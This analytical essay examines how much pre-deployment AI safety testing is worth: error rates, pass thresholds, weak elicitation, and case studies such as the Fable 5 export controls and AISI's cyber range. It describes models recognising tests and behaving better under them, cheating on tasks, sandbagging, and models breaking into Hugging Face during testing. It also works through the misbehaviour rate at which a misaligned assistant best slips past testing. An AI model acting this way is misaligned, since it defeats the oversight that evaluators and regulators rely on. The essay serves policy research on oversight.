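If a task is so long that even a capable model seldom finishes it, testers can divide it into milestones and start the model just before each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, re-examined a 2024 test of this kind, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many real-world attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the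 model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the limit is 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to 10 attempts.

Even the smaller figure assumes that nothing makes all the milestones easier at once. If a user found one instruction that got a model past every milestone, multiplying their separate probabilities would badly understate the danger. The calculation also assumes that a model is no more likely to pass a milestone when it gets there by itself than when testers place it there.

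### What false positives cost

In the worked example, each percentage point of false positives reduces the test's value by $196 million, about twice what a percentage point of sensitivity adds, because acceptable models are much more common. At a false-positive rate of about 29%, the test would have no value.

The rarer the danger, the more false positives matter. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a test for something present in one case out of 250,000. Raising the test's false positive rate from zero to one in 13,000 lowers the share of positive results that are right from 100% to 4.9%. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 90% only reduces that share from 4.9% to 4.5%.

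False positives may also be too rare to measure, so the rule of three applies again. If a test has produced none in 13,000 trials, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. A regulator who used that upper limit to be cautious would conclude that only 1.7% of positive results were right, and might then ignore a real warning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), by the same three researchers, warns that upper limits can backfire in this way when used in decisions. It recommends working with the full range of plausible rates, weighted by everything already known about them.

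### Setting the pass mark

A regulator can reduce one kind of error by moving the pass mark, but this increases the other. Suppose that testers send a model 1,000 independent prompts, and that a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1% of them and an acceptable one to 0.5%. The table uses the costs and the 2% prior from the worked example, and shows what happens if the government restricts every model that reaches a given number of harmful responses.

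| Harmful responses that lead to restriction | Share of dangerous models restricted | Share of acceptable models restricted | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nearly 100% | 99% | −$9.9 billion |
| 6 or more | 93% | 38% | $1.4 billion |
| 9 or more | 67% | 7% | $5.1 billion |
| 12 or more | 30% | 0.5% | $2.8 billion |
| 15 or more | 8% | 0.02% | $0.8 billion |

The best threshold is nine, even though a third of dangerous models would still pass. Requiring a clean result would be far worse than not testing.

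The best mark depends on the costs. A dangerous model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to respond harmfully to any given prompt, so each extra harmful response roughly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion instead of $500 billion, the government should act when the odds of danger are about a quarter as high, and the best mark falls from nine to seven.

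Drug regulators face the same choice. In the usual drug trial design, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it targets. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do patients the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard is too lenient for that disease.

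In the 2015 working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo scored harm from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability. The side effects of a useless drug scored 0.07 for every disease, while going without an effective drug scored 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. By these scores, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but somewhat less bad for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm a trial does while it runs, by exposing participants to a drug that may not work and making everyone else wait for one that may. Then, assuming even odds that the drug works, they looked for the combination of trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm. The best trial for pancreatic cancer had about 1,000 patients in each group, compared with 2,400 for prostate cancer, partly because delay does more harm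 when the disease is more severe.

Approving a useless drug corresponds to releasing a dangerous model, and the results suggest that different AI dangers should have different pass marks. A test for help with biological weapons should have a stricter mark than a test for help with minor fraud, and the mark should be looser for a model whose restriction would deprive the public of more. AI regulators would have much less data, though. Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up how many people each disease kills, while regulators would have to guess how much harm an AI catastrophe would do. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assumed that a drug was as likely to be useless as effective, and even odds would be a strange starting point for a model that most experts expected to be safe.

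They also show how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. This may be more useful for AI, because it lets outsiders check a regulator's threshold against its stated views. With the 2% prior in the example above, a regulator that restricted models at seven harmful responses would be acting as if a catastrophe would cost between about $1.2 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

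## Tests that understate what a model can do

Running more trials reduces only random error. Suppose a model could complete 55% of a set of hacking tasks with good tools, but completes 35% with the tools testers give it. Running each task 100 times instead of ten would measure the 35% more precisely. A regulator that clears models scoring below 50% would clear this one either way, and the larger sample would make that mistaken result look more certain.

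Testers may lack the time, tools or access to find everything a model can do. The model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or the developer may release a different version from the one that outsiders examined. A failed test therefore shows only that these testers didn't get this version to do the task.

### Too little time and too little access

To elicit a model's full abilities, testers connect it to software tools, try many kinds of instructions, give it more computing time for each task, and sometimes train it further. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats proper elicitation as a condition for valid findings. It also advises testers to separate what a model can't do from what it refuses to do, since a model that declines a biology question may be able to answer it.

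Outside testers rarely have much time for this work. The table shows testing times listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on developers' and testers' own reports.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
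| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models on the list, only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, came close. The 30 days in the June executive order would be about enough if agencies got all of them. The list has weaknesses because miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results, and many developers don't publish testing times.

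Apollo Research was also offered Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Declining was better than rushing an assessment, but it gave decision-makers nothing to act on.

Testers still seem to be short of time and access. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a cap on its use, so they run out of queries before they can finish a thorough test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to testing being voluntary, since testers who depend on a company's goodwill have to avoid upsetting it. This is a good argument for a mandate, because a law could guarantee a minimum of time and access.

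*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers lack besides time. Most have "black-box" access, which lets them send the model queries and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. "White-box" access lets testers examine all of the internals and train the model further. Testers also tend to know little about the training data, the developer's own test results or the safeguards. A version without refusals or filters helps in tests of ability, because both can hide what the model can do.

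Charnock and colleagues argue that fuller access would reduce false negatives, and false positives too, because testers could rerun and debug their tests. It would also take up developers' staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Their qualitative argument gives good reason to think that weak access lowers scores, but it doesn't show by how much, so a regulator can't use it to correct a score.

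Testers can also run out of hard tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before saying so with confidence.

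### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the rates Anthropic published for transcripts reaching that score: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

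These recognition rates don't show how wrong the audits are. An audit is too favourable if the model behaves better when it detects a test, but recognition does no harm if the model behaves the same. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and cheema complains that readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the results.

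A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly by putting models in an environment that tempted them to cheat on a task, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Testers who used only the labelled version would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold, and more runs would not have corrected the error.

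The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The label was also far more obvious than anything in a careful test. But the design is right, because only one sentence changes between the two conditions. A regulator could require developers to repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

Without such a comparison, a falling rate of bad behaviour is hard to interpret. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open-weight models through more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out deception, cheating and similar behaviour. The rate of such behaviour ranged from 14% to 73% across the models. Newer generations sometimes did dramatically better than older ones, which could mean they were safer or better at recognising tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) has the same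 worry about companies' alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmark.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. There is less evidence for this. In one recorded case, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on a biology test in its written reasoning, but then submitted the right ones. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also requires access to the model's reasoning, which some testers don't have.

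### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 within three days. The released version may be more capable than the one tested. miclchen warns that the differences could be meaningful, but miclchen's list gives only dates, not how much scores changed between versions. A mandate could solve much of this problem by requiring a shorter repeat test on the final version.

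A pre-release test has zero sensitivity to harm that occurs before the final version exists, however good the testers are. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version couldn't have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It would gain business from such a rule, but its point about timing holds regardless. The SAFE draft's tests before internal use would partly address this problem.

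METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, rather than a single model just before its release.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The first step of its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and recognize tests more often, than it believes.

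In October, three METR researchers reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

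The reviewers' doubt about detection matters more here than their agreement. A method that would report low risk whether or not the risk is low has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reviewers agreed because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, but that judgment also depends on measurements of ability, which weak elicitation and sandbagging would distort. It could also stop being true as models improve.

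The review was brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The company has since given a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this access as a way to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's.

With fuller access, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of AI doing AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even access to confidential evidence doesn't settle everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of that evidence had several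 plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusions.

### The evaluator and the model as players in a game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a model that may be misaligned, whereas statistical formulas for testing usually assume that a model's behaviour is fixed, like a drug's. The model needn't have desires or understanding for this to apply. Volkswagen's diesel cars had neither, but they detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them because engineers had programmed them to.

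In one example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them reveals deliberately insecure code. Users then give the assistant 10,000 tasks. A misaligned assistant gains from each piece of insecure code it delivers after release, and gains nothing if the company doesn't release it. How much the company learns from a pass depends on what the assistant can tell about its situation.

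| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| It misbehaves on a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| It adapts, but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% |
| It adapts, and can always tell | 100% | 50% |

The middle row comes from a simple calculation. If the assistant misbehaves with probability q on every task, it passes N tests with probability (1 − q)^N, and its gain after release is proportional to q. Its expected gain is therefore largest when q is 1/(N + 1), or about one in 1,000 here. An assistant with that rate has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it delivers about ten pieces of insecure code after release.

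By the same formula, with 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, a misaligned assistant's best rate of writing insecure code falls to about one in 10,000, but its chance of passing is still 37%. A pass on the longer test is therefore no better evidence that the assistant is aligned, though a misaligned assistant that gets through does less damage, writing about one piece of insecure code instead of ten.

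Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. If real use often contains signs that tests lack, a misaligned assistant may pass every test, however many are added, but if the signs are mostly in the tests, they can still catch it. Evaluators must also recognise harm. peralice at first thought some of the grader's flags on Fable 5.2 were errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions didn't match the code.

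These are simple models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. But a rule that releases every model with a clean record relies on the top row of the table, and the evidence on test recognition makes that row harder to defend for newer models. Before relying on a pass, a government needs some reason to believe the model couldn't tell the test from real use, or would have behaved the same if it could.

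### What happens to the worked example

The worked example assumes a 2% prior probability that a model is dangerous. Under that assumption, a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and flags 10% of acceptable ones is worth $3.8 billion. The effect of lower sensitivity on this value depends on whether the false-positive rate also falls.

Weak elicitation lowers the scores of all models. If it halved both rates, to 30% and 5%, the test's value would also halve, to $1.9 billion. A regulator that knew how much weak elicitation lowered scores could recover some of the loss by lowering the score at which it restricts a model.

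Test recognition can be more damaging, because it may hide dangerous models without reducing the false alarms. Suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught now pass. Sensitivity (s) falls to 0.3, while the false-positive rate stays at 10%. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags six of the 20 dangerous ones and still flags 98 acceptable ones:

V = $9.6 billion × 0.3 − $1.96 billion = $0.92 billion

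Halving the test's sensitivity has cut its value by three quarters. V reaches zero when s is about 0.204, the break-even sensitivity, where a flag raises the probability of danger only to the 4% threshold. At lower sensitivities, the government should ignore the result, so the test is worth nothing. With these costs and this prior, a useful test has to flag dangerous models slightly more than twice as often as acceptable ones.

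### False reassurance

Even a test that has no value to a government that knows how accurate it is can do harm if the government misjudges its accuracy. The proof that free information never does harm on average assumed that the decision-maker knows the test's accuracy. The table shows what happens if the government believes that the test catches 60% of dangerous models and acts on that belief.

| True sensitivity | 2% prior, government knows it | 2% prior, government believes 60% | 5% prior, government knows it | 5% prior, government believes 60% |
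|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 30% | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 20% | $0 | −$0.04 billion | $0 | −$2.1 billion |
| 10% | $0 | −$1.0 billion | $0 | −$4.5 billion |

At a 5% prior probability of danger, the government restricts models by default. It releases those that pass the test because it believes their probability of danger is 2.3%. If the test actually catches only 20% of dangerous models, the probability after a pass is 4.5%, and the government should have kept the restriction. Testing then leaves it $2.1 billion worse off per model than no testing would.

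At a 2% prior, the losses in the table come from false alarms, because the government would have released the models that pass even without testing them. But a pass can still do harm if it leads officials to drop other precautions. Suppose monitoring a released model costs $3 billion and halves the chance of catastrophe. If the test catches 60% of dangerous models, the expected loss from a model that passes is $4.5 billion, so monitoring would save about $2.2 billion, less than it costs. If the test catches only 20%, the expected loss is $8.9 billion and monitoring would save about $4.5 billion. In that case, a government that skipped monitoring because of the pass would lose about $1.5 billion per model.

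Some critics go further and argue that testing will stop working for highly capable AI, so a safety regime built on it creates a false sense of security. Kovařík and colleagues take this view seriously but consider the evidence for it far from conclusive. The table suggests a narrower worry, that the government will rely on a pass to relax a restriction or drop a safeguard. Overrating a test does no harm as long as the government would make the same decisions if it knew the truth.

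### What would show that elicitation had improved

Defenders of testing can reply that low sensitivity is a fault of current practice that more time, better tools and fuller access would fix. In the worked example, raising sensitivity from 30% to 60% with the same false-positive rate is worth $2.9 billion per model, before the cost of the extra work. That would pay for a great deal of elicitation. But a longer testing period or a larger budget doesn't prove that the test catches more, so a regulator would need evidence that sensitivity had improved.

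Testers could report results for the same model and tasks at several levels of testing effort. If the score was still rising when time ran out, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the score had levelled off across several quite different methods, the model is less likely to be much more capable than its score suggests, although a model that was deliberately underperforming could produce the same pattern.

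A developer could train some models to hide a dangerous ability, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask testers to find them without saying which they are. The share that testers find would directly estimate the test's sensitivity. Even a few planted models would be informative. A test at the break-even sensitivity of 20.4% would catch both of two planted models only 4% of the time, and catching ten out of ten would make any sensitivity below about 74% implausible. The estimate carries over to real models only if the planted ones hide their abilities in a similar way, which nobody can be sure of.

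To measure the effect of test recognition, developers could run the same scenarios with and without signs of a test and publish the difference, as peralice did on a small scale. After release, testers could compare their results with what users get the model to do. Each dangerous ability that users find and testers missed is a false negative, and a record of these would gradually replace guesses about the tests' sensitivity with data. METR already considers evidence from outside its own tasks. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists as evidence both public information about how AI performs in the real world and noteworthy absences of evidence.

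Improved tests may become less reliable as models advance. Kovařík and colleagues point out that more capable AI will help people build realistic tests but will also be better at telling them from reality, and it isn't clear which will improve faster. Tests that read a model's internals may be harder for the model to fool than ordinary benchmarks, but Kovařík and colleagues don't assume that those tests will remain reliable either. Testers would therefore have to repeat these checks for each new generation of models.

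Checking how well a test works can be worth money even if it doesn't improve the test. Suppose the government thinks a test is equally likely to have a catch rate of 60% or 10% for dangerous models, and that at 10% a flag provides no information. If the government can't find out which rate is correct, its best policy is to act on the flags, and the test is worth an average of $1.4 billion per model. If it can find out, it acts on the flags only when the rate is 60%, and the average rises to $1.9 billion. Finding out is therefore worth $0.5 billion per model.

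## Whether a result changes what is done with the model

Even a perfectly accurate test has no value if the people who could act on its result would do the same thing whatever it was. In the earlier examples, a test had no value when the probability of danger was too low or too high for any result to change the decision. A test also has no value when testers have no power over the release, or when a company will keep to its launch date regardless of the result.

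The worked example assumed that the government restricts every flagged model. If it restricted only a quarter of them, chosen at random, the test would prevent a quarter as many catastrophes and cause a quarter as many false alarms, so its value would fall from $3.8 billion to $0.95 billion per model. Going back to restricting every flagged model would add $2.85 billion, while raising the test's sensitivity from 60% to 100% and still restricting only a quarter of flagged models would add only about $1 billion.

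### The possible actions and who can take them

| Action | What the developer can do | What the US government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Train the model to refuse more requests, add filters, monitor users | Press for changes in return for lifting other restrictions |
| Limit access | Release the model only to vetted users | Persuade the developer, or use export controls |
| Postpone | Delay the launch for as long as it likes | Ask for up to 30 days of early access, which the developer may decline |
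| Refuse release | Cancel the launch | No AI law grants this power, though several bills would |
| Withdraw | Switch off a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded | Use export controls, as it did in June 2026 |

Developers hold most of the power to act on a test result, and the government's powers are informal or borrowed from other laws. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described federal policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If nobody outside government knows which results lead to which responses, developers can't plan for a bad result, and the public can't tell whether a restriction followed from a test.

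A wider choice of actions often makes a test more valuable, but a cheap and effective action can make the test unnecessary. Suppose developers could add safeguards that cost $5 billion per model in lost benefits and prevent 90% of catastrophes. Without a test, the government should require them on every model, for an expected loss of $6 billion instead of $10 billion. With the test, it should require them only on flagged models, for an expected loss of $5.15 billion. The safeguards leave the public better off, but they reduce the value of the test to $0.85 billion. If the safeguards cost $4 billion, the government should require them whatever the test finds, so the test is worth nothing.

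### Designing a test backwards from the decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators start with the decision their test will inform. Before writing the test, they should work out who might cause harm and how, which abilities would make the critical difference to that person, and how much of each ability is dangerous.

In their example, an official must decide whether to allow a model's release and worries that software developers without security training could use it to attack the power plants or water systems where they work. The developers can already program and know the network from the inside, so the official would learn little from testing the model's general programming skill or its ability to research a target from outside. They lack the ability to move from one computer to the next without setting off standard security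 software. A model could improve greatly at hacking in general without changing this official's decision.

Gekker and colleagues also want everyone to agree on the threshold before testing starts, because a dispute does much more damage once the results are in. They base this advice on their experience building cyber tests, and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it by experiment. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a similar goal, that testers define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold and that crossing it triggers certain actions. AISI thought the science was too new for outside testers to certify that a system is safe.

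Under AISI's approach, a test result can also lead to more testing. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result triggers closer work by experts, which can take several weeks. A quick test can therefore be worth running even if nobody would restrict a model on its result alone.

Committing to a response in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result shortly before a launch. But a badly chosen threshold then leads directly to bad decisions. A law could reduce both problems by specifying the expected response to each result and allowing the responsible official to depart from it only if they give written reasons.

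### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards off to see what the model can do, or with them on to see what users can get it to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that decision-makers need both results and describes what each combination implies.

| Dangerous ability with safeguards off? | Do the safeguards hold? | What the results support |
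|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Release is probably safe, even with downloadable weights |
| No | No | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Yes | Yes | Release through the developer's own servers may be safe; publishing the weights is not |
| Yes | No | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

Test results with safeguards off matter most for deciding whether to publish the weights and how carefully to protect them from theft. Results with safeguards on matter most for deciding whether to offer the model to the public as a hosted service, but they give only a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do, because attackers keep finding new ways past safeguards.

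In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards, and that outside testers mostly had access to models with safeguards on. If a mandate doesn't specify which version to test, an official could get the wrong result for the decision they have to make.

### When developers acted on bad results

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, because its tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. That December, the UK government (2025) said that AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were in wide use.

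The clearest cases come from OpenAI in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that early test results for its forthcoming Astra model were strong enough that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. It later concluded that Astra had reached the level, which, in a statement quoted by OODA Loop, "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company paused the model about a month before its September launch. OpenAI then offered it first to a limited set of organisations, according to The National (2026). When OpenAI tested attempts to get past the model's safeguards and obtain hacking help, Astra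 refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A few weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns.

These cases show that companies sometimes act on bad results. They are weaker evidence of how often companies do so, because a company has more reason to publicise a launch it postponed than a warning it overruled. OpenAI would probably have improved Astra's safeguards somewhat whatever the tests found, so only the improvement beyond that counts towards the tests' value.

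Some restrictions may have little to do with test results. In June, OpenAI initially limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limit to pressure from the Trump administration. If the administration would have insisted on the limit whatever the tests found, it was not a benefit of testing.

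### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

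Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

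Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Suppose researchers could find a bypass this narrow in 95% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. Finding one would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to only 2.1%, below the 4% threshold in the worked example.

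This account comes from Anthropic, which lost its product, and the government may have known more than it told the company. The bypass was also evidence about Fable's safeguards, whatever it revealed about the model's abilities. Someone who gets past a filter in one place within three days may get past it elsewhere. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which doesn't identify a danger that outsiders could check. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model did.

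On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

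The report therefore changed what happened to the model, which is necessary but not sufficient for information to have value. If the blocked behaviour was as routine as Anthropic says, users lost access for nearly three weeks, and some convenience after that, for little extra safety. The weeks of cooperative testing before launch had less effect on the government's decision than one outside report. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

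### The UK cyber-range results

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the hardest it had built. Its designers had deliberately left no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

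AISI ran the test on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so OpenAI had a few days to use the findings before release. AISI published them two weeks after the launch. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, publication came almost three months after launch.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI's test. The timing doesn't show that the test caused the change. OpenAI had already rated the previous model Critical, and its own framework requires strong safeguards at that level. If OpenAI would have launched in the same way even if the model's attack had failed, AISI's result had no value for the release decision.

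Test results can also inform decisions other than whether to release the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences. The test was valuable to those organisations, and earlier publication would have given them more time. A test's value is the sum of what it is worth to everyone who acts on it, so an analysis that looks only at the release decision will miss part of that value.

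The results also show why it matters which version of a model testers receive. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off. The test network also had no security staff defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test is therefore strong evidence against publishing these models' weights, but weaker evidence about the danger of the hosted versions.

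### Findings every fortnight, changes three times

Information can accumulate faster than anyone uses it, as a study of a much less dangerous system shows. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. In that time, the firm made three changes to the live agent that affected its behaviour, and it cited no findings from the reviews in its log of changes.

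Serious failures rose for about six weeks after the first change, in April, and then fell. Zhang and Esposito interpret this as a sign that a problem had been found but not yet fixed, and conclude that fixes were probably scarcer than information. They add that a firm that prefers to bundle many fixes into a few updates would produce the same pattern.

The reviews may have helped in one case. Reviewers' average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in a version the firm was trying out before release, and the problem never reached the public. But the firm didn't record whether the reviews or the engineers' own checks led it to undo the work, so nobody can say what the reviews were worth. Frontier developers could avoid this uncertainty by writing down, before each test, what they plan to do after each possible result.

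Zhang and Esposito also prove a version of the zero-value result for a company that is already running an AI agent. If the company can't make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has zero value before subtracting its cost and negative value afterward. Evaluation is also worthless if repairs are free and the company can fix everything, because it would fix everything whatever the evaluation found. The cheap safeguards in the example above made the test worthless for the same reason. A government should therefore ask how much the developer can fix before launch before it sets a budget for testing.

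### What a mandate adds to existing tests

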